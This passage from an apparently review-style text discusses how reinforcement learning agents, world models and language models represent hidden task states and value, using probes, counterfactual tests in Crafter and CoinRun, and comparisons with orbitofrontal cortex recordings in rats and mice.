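For parity, $\sigma = 0$, so with $c = 0.5$ and ten steps to go, this factor is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. For division by 5, $\sigma$ is about 0.81 and the factor is 0.37.

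The last action on parity affects the reward, but the right choice depends on the count. Until an agent learns to track the count, it is rewarded equally often for 0 and 1, so it has no obvious incentive to start tracking. Division by 3 is easier to start learning because, with one random symbol to come, remainders of 0 and 1 each give a 50% chance of success, while a remainder of 2 gives none. An agent can therefore earn more reward by avoiding a remainder of 2 even before it can play well, which may be why longer A2C training helped on this task but not on parity.

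The bound assumes that the agent's later actions depend on neither its earlier action nor the symbols that follow it. This is reasonable at the start of training, but the bound may not hold once the agent begins to respond to the symbols, and learning at late steps can change weights that early steps share. Allchin therefore presents the argument as a possible mechanism, not as a proof that such tasks are unlearnable. The argument fits the finding that agents learned tasks in which reaching an accepting state settles the outcome, since later random symbols cannot undo an early success. It does not explain most of the failures on the other automata, where early actions usually kept their effect on the reward.

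### Networks trained to predict observations

An agent that also learns to predict its observations gets a training signal at every step, not only when it receives reward. Kuo and colleagues compared such predictive agents with agents that learned from reward alone. In the predictive agents, a recurrent network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy learned to act on a compressed summary of that network's activity. The summary matched the exact belief better than the corresponding layer of the reward-only agents did, especially in the reverse test. Both kinds of agent achieved nearly the best possible return in most tasks, so comparing returns would not have revealed this difference.

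The difference also showed in behavior in two of the harder tasks. One of these tasks had eleven levers. Of the first ten, one gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. The eleventh gave 1 or less, but the amount revealed which of the ten was the good one. Agents trained by reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first but failed to use this information consistently. The predictive agents used it and reached the best possible return. Letting the reward help train the recurrent network as well did not improve the match with the belief. The model of mouse behavior by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues likewise used prediction for the hidden state and reward for values and actions.

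Training an agent to predict its observations can only help it learn a hidden state that affects those observations. It did not help on parity, where the environment draws symbols at random regardless of the state. Allchin therefore gave agents on the division-by-5 task an extra symbol that identified the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. With this symbol, normalized reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.38. Training the agents to predict the symbol raised these to 0.93 and 0.47. Most of the improvement came from the better observations, although the prediction training also helped the agents handle longer sequences.

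A *world model* learns to simulate an environment so that an agent can plan or practice inside the simulation. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.99. But a probe fitted to the raw pixels did equally well, so this result is not evidence of what the models had learned. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence, because the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND but failed completely on raw pixels. However, the ball is visible on the screen, so its position is not a hidden task state.

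Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. The evidence for this is weak, because Zhang neither tried random directions for comparison nor checked whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

Velocity is a better test, because a single frame does not show it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed three world models on simple physical tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They used held-out episodes of random actions and compared each probe's error with that of a control probe fitted to shuffled targets. In most conditions, the position error was between 0% and 7% of the control's. The velocity error was 3% to 22%, and it was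 much larger for models that learned from images than for those given the physical state directly. When two of the models received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's, as it should for a sound probe when the velocity information is missing.

Good performance did not require an accurate simulation. One version of the TD-MPC2 model earned a reward of 865 on the cart task, almost as much as the 878 earned by a version that saw the full physical state. Yet when the first version predicted its own activations 30 steps ahead, the predictions explained only 5% of the variance. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that such agents may have learned shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks may make up for errors in the simulation.

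A network that predicts agents' behavior can also come to represent their goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model trained on records of agents pursuing a series of subgoals, with no labels for the current subgoal. A linear probe identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onward. These subgoals belong to the recorded agents and are hidden facts about the model's data, so decoding them does not show that the model pursues any goal itself.

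### From the policy's memory to the value estimate

The automaton experiments are the most carefully controlled of these studies, but they test something narrower than belief. The symbols an agent has seen fully determine the automaton's state, so the agent can track it by remembering and computing, without weighing uncertain evidence as it must in the two-lever task. Evidence that networks represent uncertainty has to come from tasks such as the noisy mountain hike and the missing drink.

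Allchin's probe also reads the features behind the policy's actions, so it gives only indirect evidence about value estimates. The same is true of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), which used linear decoders to read foraging agents' positions from their recurrent activity. The paper takes this as a sign of memory and planning. It is good evidence of memory, but an agent can track its position without planning ahead or estimating the value of places it might go.

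Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, looked for information about value directly in the policy's memory. They used PPO to train six types of recurrent policy to bring a simulated electrical system to rest while observing only its voltage. A linear probe recovered the system's full state from the policies' memories with an average $R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the type. They then fitted a probe for the *value gradient*, which measures how much the expected future cost would change if the state changed slightly. Its $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.91, which looks like strong evidence that the memories carry information about value.

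Most of this evidence disappears when decoding from the memory is compared with decoding from the true state. A linear rule applied to the true state already predicts the value gradient with an $R^2$ of 0.87, so a memory that tracked only the state would also seem to contain the value gradient. When Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this baseline for the states each policy visited, only one of the six types clearly exceeded it. Five of the six exceeded it after additional training that pushed the policy's memory toward the critic's own value gradient, so the memories could hold this information, but training on reward alone had mostly not produced it.

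The actor and the critic may need different representations. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which the critic's ideal representation distinguishes every possible value. This representation contains more detail about the particular game level than the actor needs, yet no policy based on it alone can always choose the best action. A hidden state that a probe finds in the actor may therefore be missing from the critic. The most direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the critic's estimate changes.

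## Testing what an agent's value estimates respond to

A value estimate is a single number, and many facts about a situation may have gone into it. An early attempt to find those facts relied on correlation. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a system that had learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network reads a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of the game's outcome, between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues scored positions from human games on familiar concepts, such as material (whose pieces are worth more) and king safety, and fitted weights $w$ that predict the network's estimate from the list of scores $c$:

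$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

They repeated this at many points in training. Material began to predict the estimate after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn for each piece. They also fitted linear probes for these and many other concepts at every layer. A later paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and had four top grandmasters study them.

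McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something else that usually accompanies it. Changing one fact while leaving the others alone could separate the two, but this is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

### Changing one thing in a saved game

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which it is easy to change one thing at a time. Each episode has a new map, and the agent sees only a small area around itself. It earns a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a cow or making a sword. Many achievements depend on others. For example, collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe,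 and collecting a diamond requires an iron one. The agent also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained. Its health declines if it runs out of food, water or energy.

They trained a PPO agent without memory and recorded 10,000 new episodes using a version saved after 10 billion steps. In their counterfactual method, they make copies of a saved game state that differ only in a chosen detail. They then run the frozen critic on each copy and check whether the values come out in the order that the game's rules imply. The success rate is the share of states for which the whole order is right. Because the copies are otherwise identical, any difference in the critic's output must come from the chosen detail.

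The diamond test used four versions of the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond, with the diamond and the iron pickaxe each either present or absent. The version with both should have the highest value, because it is the only one in which the agent can collect the diamond immediately. The test excluded states in which the agent carried enough material to make another pickaxe. The last column of the table gives the success rate that a random ordering would achieve.

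| Test | Version that should have the highest value | States | Success rate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe both present (of four) | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe both present (of four) | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant (of two, ripe and unripe) | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable and does not merely associate diamonds with reward. The ordering alone does not quite establish this. Suppose a critic added 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.1 for any iron pickaxe. It would give the four versions values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and so pass the test, without connecting the two objects at all. A stricter test would require the diamond to add more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't:

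$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) - V(\text{pickaxe}) > V(\text{diamond}) - V(\text{neither})$$

The simple critic fails this test because the diamond adds 0.5 either way. Still, it is unlikely to describe the real critic. Extra items in the inventory usually lower the real critic's estimates, and a critic that subtracted a fixed amount for a pickaxe would give its highest estimate to an inventory with the diamond but no pickaxe.

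The experiments with food and water come closer to the stricter test. Naderi and colleagues measured how much value visible water adds at different levels of health and thirst. It should add the most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and this held in 82.25% of states. The equivalent figure for cows, which the agent can eat, was 83.24%. Most of the failures involved health. When health was low, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for one that had drunk its fill in 98.47% of states. When the agent was thirsty, water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states. The critic's estimates therefore respond more reliably to thirst than to the added danger of poor health.

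Naderi and colleagues describe all this as an implicit *world model*, which is a generous term. The tests show that the value estimate depends on the right combinations of facts, but not that the network can predict what the game will look like after an action, as the world models discussed earlier can. All the saved states also come from just before a success, or a few steps before the agent ate or drank, so the tests provide little evidence about diamonds the agent would have to plan to reach. A diamond, a pickaxe and a ripe plant are also all visible, so evidence of how the critic handles a hidden task state has to come from a less direct result.

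### Inventory as a record of past rewards

Each achievement gives a reward only once per episode, so future reward depends on which achievements the agent has already completed. The observation does not include that list, and the agent has no memory to store it. Yet the critic's estimates start high and drop toward zero as the rewards run out. In one episode, the agent had collected nearly everything except a diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed low until it found one at step 610.

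Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic's value estimates depended on the inventory. They took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories, leaving everything else, including surroundings and health, unchanged. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, both observations received a lower value estimate with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

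The inventory therefore gives visible evidence of a hidden state, namely which rewards are already gone. An agent that holds an iron pickaxe must normally have collected wood, stone, coal and iron and built a table and a furnace, so this one item indicates that many rewards are no longer available. The critic can use this evidence by learning to associate what is on the screen with how much reward usually follows, without carrying a belief state from step to step.

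Policies seem to depend on the same shortcut. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, had already proposed that memoryless Crafter agents use the inventory display as a "scratchpad". Removing the display lowered one such agent's score from 10.3 to 6.9 and a recurrent agent's score from 10.4 to 7.7, so memory made up for only a little of the loss. The comparison is confounded, however, because without the display the agents also had less information about when to drink.

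If the critic uses the agent's inventory as a stand-in for the rewards left to earn, its estimates can be wrong. Defeating a zombie earns a reward but adds nothing to the inventory, so two agents can carry the same items and have different amounts of reward left. Building uses up materials, so an experienced agent can carry as few items as a beginner. The largest error would come from changing the game so that the agent starts with a full set of tools. The agent would have earned none of its rewards, but the critic would probably estimate that few remained.

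Half of the swap experiment created this situation by placing a late inventory in an early observation. The drop in value there may be correct, even though the agent's record of achievements had not changed. A value estimate predicts the reward the agent will collect under its own policy, and the policy acts on the same swapped inventory. If an agent that already has a pickaxe never makes another, it will miss the reward for making one, and its value estimate should be lower. Playing on from the swapped states and counting the rewards would show whether this happens.

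The same ambiguity affects a case that Naderi and colleagues list as a limitation. The critic usually assigns a higher value to a state with stone but no wood pickaxe than to one with both, though one might expect the opposite because collecting stone requires the pickaxe. They attribute this to the strength of the inventory effect, which they think can distort the estimates. But for an agent with no memory, a missing pickaxe suggests that the reward for making one is still to come, so that expectation may be wrong and the critic's order reasonable. The method depends on the experimenter's judgment of what the order should be.

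The inventory also makes probe results harder to interpret. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), a linear classifier used the activations of a PPO agent in Crafter to predict which of the 22 achievements the agent would unlock next, and was right 44.9% of the time. This could reflect a representation of the agent's next goal, but the items an agent carries limit what it can achieve next, so a classifier that detected only the inventory in the activations would also do better than chance.

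### Episodes that end in lava

The agent walked into lava, which kills it at once, in 69.0% of the recorded episodes. Naderi and colleagues argue that it did so because it expected only losses from continuing, not because it was clumsy. In their version of the game, death by lava carries no penalty, while an agent that slowly starves loses 0.1 reward for each of up to nine health points. Once the achievements are used up, staying alive brings little reward. Even a health point lost now and regained ten steps later produces a small net loss, $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$.

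Some of the evidence fits this account well. Just before entering the lava, the agent was down to two units or fewer of food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, yet had full health in 57.2%, so it was often just about to start losing health. Accidental entries should also happen when the agent is well fed. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of these states. Naderi and colleagues call them "depressed states", but a negative estimate means only that the critic predicted more loss than gain.

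Other figures fit the explanation less well. In more than a quarter of cases the estimate was not negative, so dying would not have improved the agent's expected return as the critic estimated it. Lava deaths were more common in episodes where the agent had collected a diamond (78.0%), as the explanation predicts, but they also ended 64.2% of the episodes without one, when a reward of 1 was still available. The percentages also need a comparison with other late-game states, because the 99.2% figure means little if the agent is nearly always short of food or water by then.

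As a remedy, Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death. It stopped ending its episodes in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants, the two hardest achievements, considerably more often. This improvement doesn't confirm the explanation, because the penalty would also teach a careless agent to avoid lava. The comparison also rests on one training run with the penalty and one without, and the two runs lowered the learning rate on different schedules.

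Applying the counterfactual method to the actor instead of the critic could provide a better test. One could take the states just before the agent stepped into lava, refill its food, water and energy, and see whether the policy still chose that step. An agent that was avoiding starvation should turn back, while one that had not learned to avoid lava should still walk in.

If Naderi and colleagues are right, the agent that dies in lava is doing what its reward favors, so the deaths are not goal misgeneralization. The fault would lie in a reward that penalized a quick death less than a slow one.

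### The wall, the coin and the critic

The critic does not choose the agent's actions, so a negative estimate from it can't by itself explain why an agent walks into lava. Langosco and colleagues showed how far the critic and the policy can diverge in their CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel, and found that it was at least as sensitive to the wall at the end of the level as to the coin. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall.

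To test whether the actor's goal was also to reach the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall or come back after passing through. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's proxy goal was to move right, while the critic's was to reach the wall.

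Training did not push the actor and critic to agree. The critic influences the actor only by evaluating the actions the agent takes, and on the training levels every step to the right also brought the agent closer to the wall. The actor could therefore learn to prefer those steps without learning what made them valuable. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so the actor never learned to stop there.

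Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted that this agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. The opposite mistake is also possible. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values, and inspecting the critic would then reveal no problem. A deep Q-network cannot have this mismatch between policy and values because it has no separate policy.

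Actors and critics represent different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compares PPO agents whose actor and critic share features with agents whose actor and critic have separate features, using the Procgen games. The separate critics' features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features did, and the separate actors' features carried 20% less. The agent's most recent action was easier to identify from the separate actors' features than from the shared features, and harder to identify from the separate critics' features.

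In these experiments, separate actors carried 37% more information about value than the shared features did, although nothing in their training required them to represent it. Their observations contained more of this information, apparently because the critic had influenced which situations the agent sought out during training. The actors had not become better at extracting it. A probe can therefore find more value information in an actor simply because the agent encountered different situations.

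### Which situations a network treats as alike

Another approach is to examine which situations a network represents as similar, rather than which facts change its output. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two kinds of similarity. Two situations can be similar because they call for the same action, or because they play the same role in the task, even if they call for different actions.

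A two-by-two grid is enough to show the difference. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward for reaching the top right.

| Cell | Best action | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (start) | Up or right | 2 |
| Bottom right | Up | 1 |
| Top left | Right | 1 |
| Top right (goal) | – | 0 |

If one reflects the grid across the diagonal from start to goal, the bottom-right and top-left cells change places, "up" becomes "right", and "down" becomes "left". The task stays the same. The two cells are therefore equivalent, and an agent needs to learn about only three kinds of cell instead of four. In general, a relabeling $g$ of states and actions preserves the task if it leaves all transition probabilities and rewards unchanged:

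$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P(g s' \mid g s, g a) \qquad r(s,a) = r(g s, g a)$$

States are equivalent if such a relabeling exchanges them. The map from the full task to the smaller one is called an *MDP homomorphism*, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task. The actions must be relabeled because otherwise the two cells would count as different, since "up" leads to the goal from only one of them.

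Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN and a PPO agent on images of a branching maze, modeled on one neuroscientists built for mice. The two networks were identical except for their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze. They then used *representational similarity analysis*, which describes a network by which situations it represents as alike rather than by what individual units do. They measured how similar the activations were for every pair of positions and averaged the results for each kind of pair.

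The DQN represented equivalent positions as similar, but not positions that merely shared a best action. PPO represented positions that shared a best action as similar, but not equivalent positions. Overlap between the two kinds of pair can't explain this pattern, because only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent and 30% shared a best action. The same pattern appeared more weakly in two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing Pong.

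The two algorithms also differ in the data they learn from. DQN stores its experience and keeps learning from old steps, while PPO learns only from recent play. To separate this difference from the training objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from recent play as PPO does. In a smaller maze, it grouped equivalent positions, like DQN, so the objective is the more likely cause. However, Deep SARSA needed extra rewards that reflected the distance to the goal. Equivalent positions are equally far from the goal, so those rewards may have encouraged the grouping.

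A simpler possibility is that DQN just grouped positions by value. Equivalent positions always have the same value under the best policy, and Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze the pattern of values coincides with the equivalence. Mirror-image situations in Pong also have equal values, so the other tasks don't show whether the network learned equivalence or only value. A task with positions that are equally valuable but not equivalent would show which it learned.

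On either reading, where a task state can be found depends on how the agent was trained. Two junctions with the same role in the maze may have dissimilar representations in a PPO network because the agent must turn left at one and right at the other. A researcher who failed to find a common representation there might conclude that the agent had not learned the structure of the task, although it solved the maze as well as the DQN did. Looking in the critic would not necessarily help, because the PPO agent's actor and critic shared most of their layers, and even the critic's own layers grouped positions by action. The critic's value estimates were also less accurate than the DQN's.

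A language model's representations can also depend on how the prompt describes the task. Halvagal and colleagues described a smaller maze in text to the model Qwen2.5-72B. With every description, the model represented positions as similar if they had the same best action. It also represented equivalent positions as more similar than their equal depth in the maze would explain, but only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree rather than listing its connections.

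All of these tasks were fully observable, and the trained agents had no memory. It is an open question whether the choice of objective has the same effect on how recurrent agents represent hidden task states. Halvagal and colleagues note that their method would need to be extended to answer it.

### Expected reward in language models

Training a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also benefits from an estimate of the expected reward. PPO normally gets this estimate from a separate critic, which can be as large as the model itself. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) found that the model's activations already contain much of this information.

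Choi and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict a model's average reward over repeated attempts at a problem. On math problems with Qwen3-4B, one probe read activations from the end of the model's reasoning, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual average. The correlation was 0.57 for a probe that read only the activations for the problem itself, before the model began to answer. Across several models and kinds of task, the first probe was about as accurate as a separate critic and often better. The researchers then used this probe in place of a critic during training, and the resulting models scored higher on average than those trained with a critic. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of reward information to a small subset of neurons, some of which represent expected reward and others prediction errors.

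These results show that expected reward can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In Choi and colleagues' method, the probe's prediction affects how training changes the model but has no direct role in choosing the next word. The prediction also doesn't have to come from anything like a goal. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the chance of getting the problem right. The model's average uncertainty about its next word predicted this chance almost as well as the activations did, with a correlation of 0.78, so the probe may mostly be measuring how difficult the problem is for the model.

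## Brains and trained networks compared on the same task

Researchers can train an agent and an animal on the same task with similar rewards, then compare their internal representations. Moneta and colleagues propose that the late layers of deep reinforcement learning networks, those just before the output, are a useful model of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the neighboring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They argue that a network has to extract the facts that value depends on to estimate value from raw input, so its late layers contain both value and those facts. In the last layer of a DQN that played Atari games, for example, screens tended to lie close together if they had similar predicted values, looked alike, or called for a similar strategy. Single units in such networks often respond to mixtures of variables, as OFC neurons do. On this view, the OFC mixes value with task state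 because any system that learns complex tasks from reward would do so.

Moneta and colleagues concede that few studies have directly compared late network layers with the orbitofrontal cortex and that the evidence is inconclusive. Most of the similarities they describe are qualitative, and no part of a network has an agreed counterpart in the brain.

### Comparing distances instead of units

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with neurons, and an agent may have 32 units where experimenters recorded hundreds of neurons. Representational similarity analysis, which Halvagal and colleagues used on DQN and PPO agents, avoids this problem by comparing distances between activity patterns. For each system, the distances form a table, the *representational dissimilarity matrix*, with one row and one column per situation. The tables are the same size regardless of the number of units or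 neurons, so researchers can correlate them. They usually correlate the ranks of the distances, because they expect only that pairs of situations far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

The two-lever task gives a small example. The table compares the agent that infers the hidden state with the double-update learner, which treats a win on one lever as a loss on the other. The situations are four histories on the left lever, and the distance is the difference in the left lever's value. The numbers in parentheses rank the distances from smallest to largest. (In both agents the right lever's value is 1 minus the left's, so including it would not change the ranks.)

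| Pair of histories | Inferring agent | Double-update learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; one reward | 0.144 (3) | 0.150 (2) |
| Nothing yet; a reward, then a failure | 0.040 (1) | 0.045 (1) |
| Nothing yet; five rewards | 0.223 (5) | 0.416 (5) |
| One reward; a reward, then a failure | 0.184 (4) | 0.195 (3) |
| One reward; five rewards | 0.079 (2) | 0.266 (4) |
| A reward, then a failure; five rewards | 0.263 (6) | 0.461 (6) |

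The two columns of ranks have a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. The double-update learner's geometry is close to that of the agent that computes hidden-state probabilities, even though the learner computes none.

### Rats and a recurrent agent

In *Validating the Representational Space of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models of Behavior*, Bruch, McClure and colleagues (2021) made the kind of direct comparison that Moneta and colleagues found lacking. They trained an actor-critic agent on the odor-sequence task and compared it with Zhou and colleagues' OFC recordings from nine rats, using the last day of training on each of the five problems.

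The agent's version of the task was simpler than the rats'. In the first of two steps in each trial, the agent saw a light and had to go to the odor port. In the second, it received an odor and chose whether to go to the well. The reward was 1 for a correct visit to the well, 0 for correctly staying away, and -1 for any mistake. The network's input was a code for the light or for one of 80 odors, plus the agent's previous action and reward. Three ordinary layers processed this input and passed it to a recurrent layer of 32 units, which fed both the actor and the critic. Bruch and colleagues treated the recurrent layer as the counterpart of the OFC. In a second agent, they replaced it with an ordinary layer of the same size.

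The second agent cannot solve the whole task. When it receives an odor, its only information about the past comes from the preceding light step, which is the same on every correctly started trial. It therefore responds to odor N the same way in sequences 2a and 2b, and is wrong in one of them. The same is true of odor O. The agent must fail on at least two of the 24 trial types, and Bruch and colleagues report that removing recurrence affected behavior on just two.

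To compare the rats with the agents, the researchers pooled the neurons of all nine rats into one population and the units of 100 separately trained agents into another. They reduced each population's activity to a smaller number of weighted sums and averaged over the 20 visits to each trial type. They then measured the distance between each pair of the 24 trial types as the angle between their activity patterns, which gave 276 distances for each population.

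Any two systems that separate rewarded from unrewarded trials will share much of their geometry, so a high correlation between these distances would prove little by itself. Bruch and colleagues therefore tested the null hypothesis that the agent represents the position in a sequence but not which of the four sequences it is in. If so, swapping the sequence labels within a position would make no difference. They swapped the labels at random 100,000 times and counted how often the shuffled agent matched the OFC as well as the real one did. For the recurrent agent, this never happened in any of the five problems, which gives $p = 0.00001$, the smallest value the test can produce.

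The correlations appear only as bars on a scale from 0.92 to 1.00, without exact values. The average for the shuffled agents also falls within this range, so much of the match seems to come from structure that shuffling preserves. The evidence is therefore the gap between the real and shuffled agents rather than the size of the correlation.

Bruch and colleagues next used canonical correlation analysis to test whether activity shared by the two systems produces the similar geometry. On half of the rats' visits, they found ten weighted sums of OFC activity that rose and fell with ten weighted sums of the agent's activity. They then recalculated the distances on the other half of the visits using only those ten sums. These distances closely matched those in the full OFC activity, and again none of the 100,000 shuffles did as well in any problem. The leading shared factors were current value,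 odor overlap and the alternating pattern along the sequence, the same three that Zhou and colleagues had found in common across problems in the rats.

Finally, they trained a classifier on the agent's activity in two problems and used it to predict the correct response from the rats' OFC activity in the other three. Its accuracy improved as the rats and the agent trained. High accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the sequences have the same pattern of rewards except at positions 4 and 5 of 2b. A classifier that had learned only the usual pattern would be right on 22 of the 24 trial types, or 92%.

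### What removing recurrence changed

The agent without recurrence still shared much of the OFC's geometry but misplaced the trials with odors N and O. The match in distances was significant in only two of the five problems ($p$ from 0.002 to 0.19), and the test of shared activity was also significant in only two ($p$ from 0.0002 to 0.997). The recurrent agent reproduced the OFC's geometry better in all five problems. A classifier trained on the agent without recurrence did worse on the rats' data and stopped improving after the first training episode.

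Bruch and colleagues conclude that information about the past is important for representing this task correctly. The result supports that conclusion well, but it is weaker evidence about hidden task states than it might seem. At odors N and O, the two sequences differ in reward and correct response as well as in hidden state. Swapping sequence labels at those positions also mixes rewarded with unrewarded trials, so an agent that used its memory only to infer the current reward could still beat the shuffled versions.

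Odor M would be a better test because the current reward and correct response are the same in both sequences, but Bruch and colleagues do not analyze it separately. Even a match at M could reflect either the hidden state or the discounted return, since both differ between the sequences, as they do in the rat recordings. With the agent's discount factor of 0.5 and two steps per trial, the returns differ widely, at about 0.27 in 2a and 0.08 in 2b.

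The comparison also covers only one brain region. Schiereck and colleagues found that other parts of the cortex carry information about hidden states too, and the recurrent agent might have matched them equally well.

### A network with random connections

A network can resemble the OFC even if its internal connections never learn anything. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition*, built a model around a *reservoir*, a recurrent network with fixed random connections. Theirs has 500 units, each with about a one in ten chance of connecting to any other. Only the connections from the reservoir to the two output units, one for each choice, change with experience. After each trial, the connection from a reservoir unit with activity $y$ to an output unit changes by

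$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r])\,(y - y_{th})\,z$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r - \mathbb{E}[r]$ is the prediction error, $y_{th}$ is a threshold, and $z$ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. If a choice turns out better than expected, the units that were active gain more influence in favor of that choice.

In the simplest task, only one of two options gives a reward, and the rewarded option switches every 100 trials. The reservoir receives the last choice and whether it was rewarded, and the model uses this to make its next choice. The model adapted faster over successive reversals, as intact animals do. Without the reward input to the reservoir, it still learned from prediction errors but did not speed up in this way. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare this version to an animal with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC).

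The reward input matters because it gives different situations different activity patterns. If a unit responds whenever the last choice was A, learning strengthens its influence in favor of A while A is rewarded, then undoes this after a reversal. A unit that responds only when the last choice was A *and* it was rewarded is active only while A is the good option, so a reversal leaves its connections almost unchanged. Another unit responds when A went unrewarded, and it learns to favor B. Once these connections are in place, the model can follow a reversal without further learning. When the researchers stopped all learning at the fiftieth reversal, the model still adapted to reversals within a few trials.

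Removing units at the moment of choice confirmed this explanation. When the researchers removed 50 units that responded to "A and rewarded", the trained model failed to reach the performance criterion in more than half of the blocks in which A was the rewarded choice. Removing 50 units that responded to A alone impaired performance much less.

The model therefore learns a useful task state, but that state only combines the last choice and its outcome. This is enough when rewards are certain, because a single outcome reveals which option is good. It is not a belief state, because the reservoir's activity resets at the start of each trial and the model cannot distinguish a first win from a fifth in a row. An agent with a belief state would distinguish them in the two-lever task. The researchers also acknowledge that their learning rule fails when a task requires information from several trials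 back. The odor sequences require such information.

The same kind of reservoir also reproduced most of the types of value neuron found in the juice experiments. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had sorted OFC neurons into ten categories, such as offer value and chosen value, and the reservoir contained units in nine of them. The tenth was rare in the monkeys as well. Nobody had adjusted the reservoir's internal connections to the task, so finding these types of neuron in a brain region doesn't show that the region learned to compute value. Hennig and colleagues similarly found that belief probes worked on networks with random recurrent connections.

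A purely random network is still unlikely to be a good model of the OFC. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues list as a prediction of such a model that the OFC should represent different stimuli about equally strongly, regardless of their relevance to the task. But as Zhou and colleagues' rats learned, their OFC gradually lost the distinctions between opening odors that called for the same response, which is what we would expect if connections within the OFC change with learning.

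### Slow learning in connections, fast learning in activity

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested directly whether connections in the OFC have to change. Mice licked left or right for water. On each trial, the probabilities that the two sides would be loaded with a reward were either 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.525 and 0.175, and they changed every 60 to 80 trials without a cue. A loaded reward stayed in place until the mouse collected it, so a neglected side became more likely to hold one.

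The researchers also trained five recurrent actor-critic networks on the task. Each network updated its weights only at the end of a 500-trial session, so within a session it could adapt only through its activity, like the recurrent agents that Botvinick and colleagues describe. This combination of slow learning through weights and fast learning through activity is called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

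Both mice and networks learned to favor the side that had recently paid more. To test whether the mice relied on the same division between slow and fast learning as the networks, Hattori and colleagues used a light-sensitive protein that stops OFC connections from strengthening but leaves existing ones intact, activating it for three seconds after every choice. In mice still learning the task, this delayed improvement over 30 sessions. In expert mice, it had no detectable effect on trial-to-trial adjustment to rewards.

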